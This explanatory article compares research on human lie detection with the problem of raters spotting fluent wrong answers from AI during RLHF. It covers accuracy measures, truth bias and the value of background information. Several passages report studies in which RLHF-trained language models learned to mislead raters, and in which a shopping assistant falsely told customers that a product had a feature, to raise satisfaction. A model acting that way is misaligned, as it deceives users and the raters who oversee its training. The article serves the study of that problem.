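# How well can people catch confident wrong answers from AI? What research on lie detection suggests

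## What does a rater do, and how is the accuracy of such judgements measured?

Developers of AI systems rely on raters, people who judge the systems' answers, to help train and evaluate those systems. Many of the answers concern things the rater does not know first-hand, and a language model can phrase a wrong answer as fluently and firmly as a right one. Psychologists have studied a related problem for decades by testing whether people can tell when a stranger is lying.

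In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork judged a language model's answers to questions about long stories. The rater saw a story, a question about it, two possible answers, and a paragraph in which the model picked one answer and argued for it. Such a paragraph can read well, mention details from the story and express no doubt, yet defend the wrong answer. The rater had three minutes to accept or reject the model's answer, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), or very roughly 3,700 English words. An adult reading at an ordinary pace gets through perhaps 750 words in three minutes, so the rater could only search the story, and the model's paragraph was the obvious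 guide to where to look.

These raters worked unaided, with the source text but no tools, reference answer or second opinion. Commercial rating is less strictly defined. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe how OpenAI's contractors read a real user's prompt to ChatGPT, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of generated replies. Under their instruction guide, replies should give "helpful and accurate assistance" in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", so accuracy is one criterion among several. Hundreds of people do this work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models overall, and that several lost their jobs for handing the task to an AI.

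Raters do not always know the subject of the answers they judge. In late 2024, contractors who assessed the truthfulness of answers from Google's Gemini lost the option to skip prompts far outside their expertise, such as a specialised question in cardiology, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*.

### How a verdict reaches the model

The best-known use of such verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the process into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Raters then compare answers from that model, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their choices. Finally, the language model answers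 many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In the usual version the reward model gives each answer a score r, and training fits the scores to the raters' choices through the formula

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A's score increases relative to the other. The formula does not take truth into account, so an answer that raters prefer gets the higher score whatever their reason for preferring it.

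Developers often collect these choices on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early work used eight grades and no tie, though the researchers reduced the result to A or B before training. Other developers ask for a score from 1 to 5 on a single answer, or a thumbs up or down. Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, uses the side-by-side format for evaluation. Lambert points out that the winning answer need not be correct. Both answers may be wrong, and the model can still learn from the rater's pick. Such a comparison doesn't show whether the rater noticed the errors, so most experiments on whether people notice errors ask for a verdict on one answer at a time.

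Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a hurried rater thinks it is correct, and what score an automated substitute for the rater gives it. Experts without a time limit can establish whether it is correct, but at great expense. Training raises the automated score, but it improves correctness only to the extent that the score agrees with the rater's judgement and that judgement is accurate.

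RLHF is now one of several components of training. In mathematics, for example, a program can often check the answer, and developers can train on the result. AI judges have also taken over much of the scoring. According to Lambert, however, leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and evaluation still depends on people to establish the correct answers against which everything else is scored.

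### Lies, errors and indifference to truth

A wrong answer is not necessarily a lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. Someone who sincerely but wrongly says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction is therefore making an honest error. A true statement can also be a lie. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by sending them to a cemetery to look for his comrade, who turns out to be hiding there. Philosophers dispute the details of the definition, and some would extend it to paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true.

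The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for what people say when they don't care whether it is true so long as it has the desired effect. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter can ignore it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) extends the idea to any process that rewards assertions for sounding convincing regardless of their accuracy. This broader definition doesn't require anyone to intend deception, so it is easier to apply to a language model than the concept of lying.

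Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) quantified the distinction in *Machine Bullshit*. For each statement, they recorded p, the probability a model gave that it was true when asked in a multiple-choice question, and y, which is 1 if the model's answer to a user presented the statement as true and 0 if false. Their index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between p and y. If the claims follow the model's own estimates, r is near +1 and the index is near 0. This includes honest mistakes, where the estimates themselves are wrong. If the claims systematically reverse the estimates, as a liar's would, r is near −1 and the index is again near 0. An index near 1 means the claims are almost unrelated to the estimates.

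In one test by Liang and colleagues, an AI shopping assistant had no information on whether a product had a feature the customer wanted. Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024, said the feature was there in 20.9% of these cases before RLHF and in 84.5% after a round of RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The model's estimates of the truth stayed much more accurate than its statements, so Liang and colleagues attributed the change to a weaker link between the two rather than to confusion about the facts. The test used a model that is now old and a reward with a single narrow aim, and the probability a model gives to a multiple-choice option is only a rough proxy for belief. Still, this is a fairly clear case of false statements that fit neither "lie" nor "honest error".

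A rater cannot see from the text which of these processes produced a wrong answer. Similarly, a participant in a lie-detection experiment judges a stranger's statement with no independent way of finding out what happened. Both have to rely on the wording, the plausibility of the content and whatever they already know, so the central finding on lies, an average accuracy of about 54%, gives some reason to worry about raters. But the participant decides whether the speaker believes the statement, while the rater decides whether it is true. The person who sincerely reported the weapons would count as honest in the experiment, but a rater should mark the report as wrong.

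### Measures of accuracy

Both kinds of experiment sort verdicts in the same way, so they can use the same measures. Suppose a rater approves 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The rater's true acceptance rate is 80%, and the false acceptance rate, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate, is 60%. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers the rater rejects, in this case 40%. In a study of lying, the catch rate is the share of lies that a judge marks as lies.

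Suppose this rater judges 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong. The rater approves 40 of the right ones and rejects 20 of the wrong ones, so 60 verdicts are correct and the accuracy is 60%. But the rater also approves the other 30 wrong answers, making 70 approvals when only 50 answers are right. Psychologists call this truth bias, the tendency to judge more statements true than the evidence warrants.

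Accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of the judged items that are in fact wrong answers or lies. Consider someone who approves everything without reading it. On the even mix this person scores 50%. If nine answers in ten are right, the same behaviour scores 90%, and it still catches nothing. The rater who reads the answers scores only 76% on that mix, with 72 right answers approved and 4 wrong ones rejected out of 100. Anyone who hired by percent correct would take the person who does not read. (The base rate also affects how much a single approval reveals about an answer.)

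Signal detection theory, a set of methods that psychologists share with engineers, separates the ability to tell right from wrong answers from the readiness to say yes. It supposes that every answer leaves the rater with an impression of correctness, stronger or weaker, and that the rater approves whatever exceeds some personal threshold. The impressions from right answers form one bell curve and those from wrong answers another, with the same spread and a good deal of overlap. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Researchers estimate it from the acceptance rates:

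d′ = z(true acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area below it. For the invented rater, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.60) is about 0.25, so d′ is about 0.59. A rater who can't tell right answers from wrong ones has a d′ of 0.

Raters with the same ability can behave very differently. A suspicious rater who approves 40% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones also has a d′ of 0.59 and scores 60% on an even mix, but catches twice as many of the wrong answers. This rater also rejects most of the right ones.

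| Rater (invented) | Right answers approved | Wrong answers caught | Accuracy when half are right | Accuracy when nine in ten are right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 40% | 60% | 76% | 0.59 |
| Suspicious | 40% | 80% | 60% | 44% | 0.59 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% | 0 |

(The formula for d′ has no value when a rate is exactly 100%. The last rater gets a 0 because right and wrong answers fare identically.)

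To tell whether raters have become better at the task, one needs the true acceptance rate as well as the catch rate. A warning that many answers are wrong might raise the catch rate by moving the raters' threshold, without improving their judgement.

Some studies ask for a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. Wen and colleagues had their raters choose 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% and counted anything above 50% as approval, but they could have chosen a different cut-off. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", does not depend on a single cut-off. The curve plots the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area beneath it equals the chance that a random right item gets a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC uses only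 the order of the scores, so it does not matter whether "75%" means three chances in four. It also works for scores that don't come from a human judge, such as a reward model's score or the length of an answer.

If the bell-curve assumption is right, a d′ of 0.59 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.66. In the side-by-side comparisons used in RLHF, a rater with this ability who chose between one right and one wrong answer based only on which seemed more correct would pick the right one about two times in three.

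## How accurate are people at telling lies from truths?

The hypothetical lenient rater above scored 60% on an even mix of right and wrong answers. People who judge whether strangers are lying rarely do that well. The usual figure for their accuracy, 54%, comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier experiments. It covers 206 documents dated 1941 to 2005, about a third of them unpublished, in which 24,483 people judged the honesty of 4,435 others.

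### What the experiments were like

In a typical experiment, 41 judges each saw and heard 16 strangers make one statement lasting about 52 seconds. For nine out of ten groups of judges, exactly half the statements were lies, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. Most judges were college students, and they had to decide on the spot. Only 12% of the groups of judges had any special incentive to get the answer right, whereas about 40% of the groups of speakers had some incentive to be believed.

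Bond and DePaulo wanted to know how well people tell lies from truths without help. They left out experiments in which the judges received training, were told what to pay attention to, already knew the speakers, or could consult polygraph records or a systematic coding of the statement. They also left out experiments with only lies or only truths, because these can't show whether a judge distinguishes between the two.

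Some critics dismissed this kind of research because laboratory lies are trivial. Bond and DePaulo reply that researchers have also studied murderers' lies and deceit during criminal interrogations, and that accuracy on high-stakes lies is still within a few points of 50%. They worry more about the lack of outside information in these studies. When people describe how they discovered a real lie, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually say they found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or another person.

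### The average and the spread

Judges correctly classified 61% of truths (their true acceptance rate) and 47% of lies (their catch rate). Their average d′ was 0.24, less than half that of the invented rater. If the bell-curve assumption holds, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57.

Individual verdicts were therefore only slightly more reliable than guessing. In experiments with equal numbers of lies and truths, a verdict of "truth" was correct 54% of the time and a verdict of "lie" was correct 56% of the time.

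The results were also fairly consistent. Among the 292 groups that gave lie-or-truth verdicts, the middle half had average accuracies between 50% and 58%. One group averaged 73% and another 31%, but averages far from 54% came mainly from experiments with few verdicts. The largest experiment, with 10,304 verdicts from 161 judges, averaged 54.3%. Bond and DePaulo estimated that without the variation due to chance in which judges took part, the averages would have a standard deviation of only 4.5 percentage points. They attribute the occasional report of 70% accuracy to luck. Accuracy was about the same in published and unpublished work, so researchers do not seem to have hidden disappointing results.

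The share of lies caught varied much more between groups than overall accuracy did, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. But groups that caught more lies also tended to accept fewer truths (a correlation of −0.53). Bond and DePaulo conclude that the groups differed mostly in how suspicious they were and much less in their ability to tell lies from truths.

### Why the authors call the ability "nontrivial"

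Bond and DePaulo nevertheless warn against dismissing people's ability to tell lies from truths, citing a second measure, the standardised mean difference d. For lie-or-truth verdicts, they took the percentage of truths that judges called true, subtracted the percentage of lies that judges called true, and divided the result by the standard deviation across judges. Over all 384 groups, including those that rated honesty on a scale, d was about 0.40. That is larger than about 60% of the typical effect sizes another team had compiled for 474 topics in social psychology.

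Both descriptions are correct because they compare the same gap with different things. Judges called about 61% of truths and 52% of lies true, a gap of 9 points. That is small if one is counting the lies that get through, but respectable compared with the variation between judges, which is partly luck. If people guessed at random on eight truths, the percentage they got right would have a standard deviation of almost 18 points. This variation depends on how many messages each judge sees. With more messages, luck would matter less and the effect size d would rise, even if nobody's judgement had improved.

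A d of 0.40 is good evidence that people have some ability to detect lies, which is what a psychologist testing a theory wants to know. But someone relying on a single verdict needs to know what percentage of verdicts are correct.

### Reading, listening and watching

Raters of AI answers usually work from text, without seeing a face or hearing a voice, but this doesn't seem to hurt their accuracy much. In the 50 studies Bond and DePaulo found that compared media directly, judges did worst with silent video. They did better with a written transcript (by a d of 0.28), with sound alone (0.37), and with sound and picture together (0.44). The differences among these three were not statistically significant. The evidence on transcripts was thinner than the rest, with only ten comparisons against silent video.

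In a newer study, *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 participants to each judge eight accounts, four of them invented, of an unpleasant event such as an accident or a crime. The accounts averaged about 250 words, and participants either read them, heard them, or watched the recordings. The researchers expected the people who watched to do worst because they thought visual cues would be distracting, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats.

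Other circumstances had modest effects on accuracy and sometimes larger ones on belief. These are averages from Bond and DePaulo's data:

| Condition | Verdicts correct | Statements judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Sound only | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Sound and picture | 54.0% | 56.3% |
| Judge is talking with the speaker | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Judge observes the speaker talking with someone else | 54.1% | 55.5% |
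| Lay judges | 53.3% | 55.7% |
| Expert judges | 54.5% | 52.3% |

Studies in different rows may differ in many ways, so controlled comparisons are more informative where they exist. In controlled experiments, people who talked with the speaker were about as accurate as onlookers but more inclined to believe the speaker. If something similar happens with chatbots, a user talking with one would be more trusting than a rater who reads the log afterwards.

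Judges were slightly more accurate when they were familiar with the speaker. In 21 controlled comparisons, judges who had already seen the speaker, or who judged the same speaker many times, were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for other judges. This may be relevant to raters who read hundreds of answers from the same model. But across studies, judges were somewhat more likely to believe a speaker they had seen before.

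### Experts, gifted individuals and confident judges

Professionals whose work exposes them to lies seem to be no better than laypeople at detecting them. Bond and DePaulo counted such people as experts, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists, customs officials, job interviewers and auditors. In nineteen studies, experts and laypeople judged the same statements. The difference in accuracy was tiny and slightly favoured the laypeople (d = −0.025, 95% confidence interval −0.105 to 0.055). The experts' small lead in the table disappears after adjustment for other differences between the studies.

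These people were experts in dealing with liars but had no special knowledge of what the speakers were talking about, such as a stranger's holiday or opinion of a friend. The comparison did not test the kind of expertise a cardiologist has when checking an AI system's answer about heart drugs, so the result is little evidence of how useful subject specialists are as raters. It suggests that experience in catching liars does not make up for a lack of knowledge about the subject.

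People also appear to differ little in their ability to detect lies. Some judges get high scores, but luck alone can produce these. If 41 judges each had a 54% chance of being right about each of 16 statements, about three of them would be expected to get at least 12 right, a score of 75% or more. In *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), Bond and DePaulo used data from 247 groups of judges to separate ability from luck. They found that the standard deviation in judges' ability was less than one percentage point, and that the best judges scored no higher than one would expect from luck alone.

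Judges differed more in how readily they believed people. Speakers also differed a good deal. Some seemed honest whether or not they were lying, and how honest a speaker seemed affected the verdict more than anything about the judge did. Later work on trust fits this pattern. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes large replication studies in which people who generally trust others believed more statements but were no better or worse at detecting lies.

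If rating AI answers were like this, a company that kept only the top scorers from a short screening test would mostly be keeping people who got lucky. This assumption is probably too pessimistic for subjects in which people's knowledge clearly varies. It is more plausible for questions that none of the candidates knows anything about, because they all have to judge the answer by how it reads.

Judges' confidence seems to be a poor guide to which of their verdicts are correct. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) pooled 18 groups of judges and found an average correlation of 0.04 between confidence and accuracy, which was not significantly different from zero. A correlation of that size would explain less than 0.2% of the variation in accuracy. Confidence was linked to a tendency to judge statements true, whether or not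 they were. Judges also felt surer about truths than about lies. This could be a sign of some ability that their verdicts didn't show, or it could arise because they called truths true more often than lies and felt surer when they judged a statement true.

People also think they are better at detecting lies than they are. In *High confidence, low accuracy* (2026), 330 adults watched videos of a person describing a picture either truthfully or falsely. Younger adults (aged 18 to 36) and older adults (55 to 91) both performed at around chance, and both groups overestimated their ability. The older adults were more confident in their verdicts but no more accurate.

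These results are a reason for caution about confidence scales like the one Wen and colleagues gave their raters. A rater who marks an answer as "100% likely to be correct" may have checked it against the source. But if the rater could not check, the lie-detection results suggest that the rating mostly reflects a willingness to believe.

### The veracity effect

Psychologists call the gap between 61% accuracy on truths and 47% on lies the veracity effect. The encyclopedia entry *Deception Detection Accuracy* attributes it to truth bias, the tendency to answer "truth" more often than "lie". People with this bias will tend to be more accurate on truths than on lies, even if they can't tell the two apart.

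In the 2006 data, the judges' bias toward believing statements accounts for the veracity effect, the gap between their accuracy on truths and on lies. In the groups for which Bond and DePaulo could calculate both rates, judges called about 57% of all statements true. Someone who did the same at random would be right on about 57% of the truths and 43% of the lies, a gap of about 14 points. The real judges classified 61.3% of the truths and 47.6% of the lies correctly, a gap of nearly the same size. Their ability to tell lies from truths therefore added about four and a half points to their accuracy on each.

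Studies have found this effect repeatedly. Participants in Bogaard and colleagues' experiment were clearly more accurate on truths than on lies. In *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies*, non-autistic participants correctly classified 70% of truths and 45% of lies, while autistic participants correctly classified 68% of truths and 26% of lies. These percentages are imprecise because each comes from about 100 verdicts. The communication researcher Levine reports that people in his research have always judged more than half of the messages honest.

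Levine's truth-default theory holds that people presume others to be honest unless something makes them suspicious. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (Levine and Serota, 2025) reanalysed the 2006 data from this viewpoint, concentrating on truth bias, the veracity effect, and the implications of using equal numbers of lies and truths, as nearly all experiments do. From a truth-default viewpoint, the 54% average deserves less attention because it combines very different accuracy rates for truths and lies. It also depends on the proportion of lies, which experimenters set far higher than in everyday conversation.

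With another proportion of lies, the same two rates give a different accuracy:

accuracy = 61% × (share of truths) + 47% × (share of lies)

Bond and DePaulo had already made this calculation for the extremes, projecting roughly 60% accuracy where hardly anyone lies and 48% where nearly everyone does. The projection assumes that judges stay equally suspicious whatever the proportion of lies. Bond and DePaulo doubted this, since people have some idea of where to expect deception. Liars also have some idea of where people expect it, and if they can choose, they would probably lie where people are most trusting.

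The two separate rates are the more useful part of the finding for a developer. If raters behaved like these judges, their accuracy would rise as a system improved, but they would still accept more than half of the remaining wrong answers.

### Newer evidence from text and from machines

The 2006 average is still the usual benchmark for unaided people. The newest large meta-analysis in the area, *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), covers computer programs that classify written or transcribed statements. Across 3,653 classification models tested on 97 datasets, average accuracy was 74.4%, after adjustment to an equal mix of truths and lies.

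This is 20 points better than unaided people, and close to the roughly 70% that people can reach with structured methods. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) lists several of these methods, such as special interviewing strategies and scoring a transcript against a list of criteria. The words of a statement therefore seem to often contain more information about its honesty than an ordinary listener uses.

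The size of the difference is uncertain, though. Only about 12% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and about 40% used fake reviews, which are an unusual kind of lie. Researchers tested fewer than a quarter of the classification models on independent data, and scores were lower in those tests. For offline experiments, which include the laboratory studies most like the older research on people, predicted accuracy was 62%, with a confidence interval from 45% to 76%. Some of the apparent 20-point advantage may therefore come from easier material.

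General-purpose language models without special training did about as badly as people. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3, both from 2024, and two newer models on 700 statements from published experiments. The statements included hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony, and interviews with students who denied cheating. The researchers told the models to apply one of seven theories of deception, and in half the runs also gave them passages from academic work on that theory. Over 39,200 verdicts, the models were right 54.6% of the time and judged statements true 58.3% of the time, both very close to the human averages.

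The choice of theory made little difference to accuracy, which ranged from 51% to 59%, but it greatly changed how many statements the models labeled true. They labeled 32% true when they followed the verifiability approach, in which a judge looks for details that someone could check, and 88% when they followed truth-default theory. Markowitz and Levine conclude that the theories gave the models a rule for uncertain cases but no extra information about who was lying.

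## Why is accuracy so close to chance?

When researchers asked people in 58 countries how they can tell that someone is lying, the most common answer in 51 of them was that liars avoid eye contact. Liars look away about as often as anyone else. Many psychologists therefore thought that judges average only 54% because mistaken beliefs lead them to rely on the wrong cues (features of how a person speaks or behaves). Another explanation is that lies leave only weak cues, so even a judge who knew all of them would do badly. Training judges to use better cues can help only if good cues exist. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested the two explanations against each other.

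### Wrong cues or weak cues?

Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for judgements about things people cannot observe directly, such as whether a patient has cancer or a stranger is lying. In lie detection, a cue's validity is its correlation with whether the speaker is lying, and its utilisation is its correlation with whether judges think the speaker is lying. Liars give somewhat less detail than truth-tellers, so the amount of detail has a validity of −0.20. Judges also tend to suspect accounts with little detail, and the utilisation is −0.37. They are right to associate less detail with lying, but they rely on detail more than its validity warrants.

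A statistical model can combine several cues to predict who is lying. A second model can use the same cues to predict whom the judges will call a liar. If the errors of the two models are unrelated, the judges' accuracy is a product of three numbers:

accuracy = R(lying) × R(verdicts) × G

Accuracy here is the correlation between judges' verdicts and whether the person actually lied. R(lying) measures how well the cues predict lying, and R(verdicts) measures how well the same cues predict the verdicts. G, the matching index, is the correlation between those two sets of predictions. G would be low if people used the wrong cues, while R(lying) would be low if lies left only weak cues.

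In the first of four meta-analyses, Hartwig and Bond correlated 66 cues with judges' verdicts on 153 groups of speakers. Eye contact had little influence on the judges, although people say in surveys that it matters. Judges paid more attention to how competent the speaker seemed and whether the account was plausible and consistent. The table shows how some of these cues correlate with being judged a liar and with actually lying. The correlations with actual lying come from an earlier meta-analysis led by DePaulo. A positive number means that speakers who showed more of the cue were more likely to be judged liars, or more likely to be lying.

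| Cue | Correlation with being judged a liar | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker seems competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| Account seems inconsistent or ambivalent | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Account is plausible | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Speaker sounds uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Amount of detail | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Speaker looks away | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |

The second meta-analysis compared the two columns for all 57 cues with enough data. Cues that were better signs of lying also tended to influence judges more (r = 0.59). But the average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.25 with verdicts and only 0.09 with lying. The two correlations differed significantly for 22 cues, and the one with verdicts was stronger each time. The analysis found no sign that judges mistook real signs of lying for signs of truth, or the reverse.

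Because those two sets of correlations came from different studies, the third meta-analysis used only the 25 groups of speakers for which researchers had measured both. The two sets agreed more closely in these groups, with an average correlation of 0.72, although individual results ranged from −0.68 to 0.97. Judges were more accurate in the studies where the agreement was closer.

The fourth meta-analysis supplied the numbers for the formula:

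0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The smallest factor is how well the cues predict lying, at 0.36. In 249 studies of other kinds of judgement, the average for how well cues predicted the facts was 0.80, and people's accuracy averaged 0.56. According to the formula, if judges of lies matched the valid cues perfectly but were otherwise the same, their accuracy would rise from 0.21 to 0.23. If lies were as predictable as the facts in those other studies, the same judges would reach 0.47.

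Hartwig and Bond calculated the matching index of 0.93 from the other three numbers, assuming that the models' errors are unrelated. If the errors are slightly correlated, as they are in other research with the lens model, the index falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Even at 0.73, perfect matching would raise accuracy only to about 0.27, so weak cues remain the larger problem.

The impression of competence fits this picture less well, because it influenced verdicts more than any other cue in the table but had almost no relation to lying. The figure for lying comes from only three studies with 90 speakers in total, so it may be wrong. If it is right, people who sound competent are believed a good deal more than they should be.

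Training people to detect lies has had little or no effect, which fits the weak-cue explanation. In one experiment that Hartwig and Bond cite, sham training in irrelevant cues improved judges slightly, as did training in real ones. False beliefs about cues may still do some harm. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, count them among the causes of poor lie detection. In the experiment by Bogaard and colleagues, people with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues were better at recognising truths, but no better at recognising lies.

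### Is belief a default or an educated guess?

Weak cues explain why judges can barely tell lies from truths, but not why they call most statements true. According to Levine's truth-default theory, the possibility of deceit normally doesn't occur to people. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) gives the example of the many psychology experiments in which a research assistant poses as a fellow participant. The real participants almost never suspect it, so their accuracy at detecting this lie is close to zero, far below 54%.

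Asking people whether a speaker is honest, as researchers do, is enough to make them suspicious. Levine thinks it is sensible to believe others by default, because most messages are honest and communication would be slow if people doubted all of them. This default does mean that people are occasionally deceived.

Judges in a typical lie-detection experiment are no longer in the default state, because the researcher has asked them to look for lies. Levine attributes their poor accuracy to demeanour, the overall impression that a speaker's cues create. Some speakers seem as honest as they are, and almost everyone judges them correctly. Others, such as smooth liars and awkward people who are telling the truth, mislead almost everyone. Across many speakers, the correct and incorrect impressions nearly cancel out. This explanation is compatible with Hartwig and Bond's results, and it fits the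 finding that speakers differ more in how honest they seem than judges do in ability. Raters of AI answers are in a similar position, because they know from the task that an answer may be wrong.

Street (2015), in *ALIED* ("adaptive lie detector"), disputes that belief is a default. Street distinguishes information about the particular statement, such as its level of detail or a later confession that it was false, from information about statements in general, such as how often people lie in this kind of situation or the belief that salespeople often lie. The less judges can learn from the particular statement, the more they rely on the general information. Since people tell the truth most of the time, the result is usually a bias towards "truth".

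On this account the bias should reverse where people expect lies, and Street cites evidence that it does. Police officers, who expect many suspects to lie to them, tend to judge statements as lies. Street also cites experiments in which people in suitable circumstances disbelieved statements as quickly and easily as others believed them. If people had to accept a statement before they could doubt it, disbelief should take longer.

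Street also objects that the list of triggers in truth-default theory is open-ended. Anything that comes before a verdict of "lie" can count as a trigger, which makes the theory hard to refute. Levine replies, in effect, that researchers have tested all its major claims and replicated the results. Street and Levine disagree mostly about how the mind arrives at belief. Both accept that judges have little to go on in the usual experiment, and that believing people is a reasonable policy when most of them are honest.

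Street's account also implies that a rater who cannot check an answer, but knows that the system is usually right, would sensibly accept it. Like the hypothetical rater who approves everything, this rater could score well without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Does distrust lower accuracy?

Even if people believe too much, making them distrustful may not make them more accurate. Earlier research mostly suggests that suspicious judges catch more lies but also reject more truths. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) reported that distrustful people even judged truth-tellers to be more deceitful than liars.

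In their first experiment, 93 students watched eight videos of people who denied stealing $100, half of them falsely. The researchers told some students to narrow their eyes while watching, to induce distrust without mentioning it, and others to open their eyes wide, to induce trust. In a small pilot study, people who narrowed their eyes had rated strangers' faces as less trustworthy. The students rated how deceitful each speaker was on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with wide eyes gave liars an average of 4.22 and truth-tellers 3.27. Those with narrowed eyes did nearly the opposite, giving liars 3.27 and truth-tellers 4.15.

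A second experiment with 54 students used silent videos and added a group with no instructions about their eyes. Each student watched only one of four videos. The distrustful students again rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, by 5.31 to 3.19, while the other two groups rated them about the same. The distrustful students who watched a truth-teller also cited more false cues, such as smiling or looking away, when they explained their ratings. Stel and colleagues concluded that distrust makes people think more deliberately, which leads them to rely on false beliefs about liars.

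Levine agrees that distrust makes people worse at recognising truths but doubts the rest. Cues such as smiling and looking away are unrelated to lying, so judges who rely on them should perform at about chance. To do much worse, they would need to rely on a cue that strongly indicates the opposite of what they think it does. Across the wider literature, judges score slightly above chance (about 0.4 standard deviations), whereas the distrustful students in the second experiment scored about two standard deviations below it. Levine suspects that the few speakers in the videos happened to be unusual.

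Stel and van Dijk (2021) reply in *Response* that earlier studies examined suspicion, which is uncertainty about someone's motives, whereas distrust is a negative expectation about those motives and may have different effects. They also point out that liars tend to move their hands less, not more as people think. Hand movements were one of the false cues, and 27.8% of the participants mentioned them. The false cues also explained only part of the effect.

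Unusual speakers cannot be the whole explanation, because the trusting and distrustful students saw the same videos. But one experiment had only eight speakers and the other only four, so the results are weak evidence of how distrust affects judgements of people in general. The second experiment also had only about nine students for each combination of eye instruction and type of speaker. A reversal this large from a change in facial expression needs to be replicated with many more speakers before anyone relies on it. The trade-off is better supported, and it gives no reason to expect that telling raters to be suspicious will improve their discrimination.

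### When accuracy rises well above 54%

People do catch lies in ordinary life, but Bond and DePaulo noted that they seldom do so by watching the liar. In *New Approaches in Deception Detection II*, Masip and Herrero asked police officers and members of the public how lies can be detected in general, then asked them to recall a lie they had discovered. Both groups mostly named behaviour when asked the general question, but mostly outside information when recalling a real case. Sánchez and Masip (2020) point out in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* that the comparison is imperfect, because one question was general and the other was about a specific lie. The recalled cases also leave out undiscovered lies.

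Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher knows who lied. In a 2010 study by Blair, Levine and Shaw, some judges saw only the speaker, while others also got background information about the events, such as where a crime happened and what the thief took. The information did not reveal who was lying, but the judges could notice when a statement contradicted known facts or described something people don't normally do. In the eight experiments that Masip and Herrero summarise, background information raised average accuracy from 57% to 75%.

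Knowledge that judges already have can serve the same purpose. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) mentions a study in which students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews were about issues on their own campus. But according to Street, the judges in Blair and colleagues' experiments benefited from background information only if the researchers encouraged them to attend to it. In *Beyond 50%*, O'Connor, Lyon and colleagues (2024) found that background information raised adults' accuracy about children's statements well above chance, but that adults became biased towards "lie" when it included specific details of how someone might have coached the child.

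An interviewer can also use evidence to expose contradictions. In an experiment by Hartwig and colleagues, all the suspects had touched a briefcase and left fingerprints, but only the guilty ones had stolen a wallet from it. If the interviewer revealed the fingerprints at the start, guilty suspects could invent an innocent reason for touching the briefcase. They often denied having been near it when the interviewer asked about it first and kept the fingerprints for the end. The 116 observers correctly judged whether a suspect was guilty 62% of the time when the evidence came late, compared with 43% when it came early.

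The same team then trained 41 police recruits in this technique and compared them with 41 untrained recruits. Each recruit had access to the evidence and interviewed one suspect. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when a trained recruit questioned them, and the trained recruits took contradictions as a sign of lying. The trained recruits were right 85% of the time, compared with 56% for the untrained recruits.

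The table shows the results that Masip and Herrero report for these studies and for one in which suspects told their story backwards. The d′ values are approximations calculated from the average accuracy rates.

| Change | Truths judged correctly | Lies caught | Overall accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
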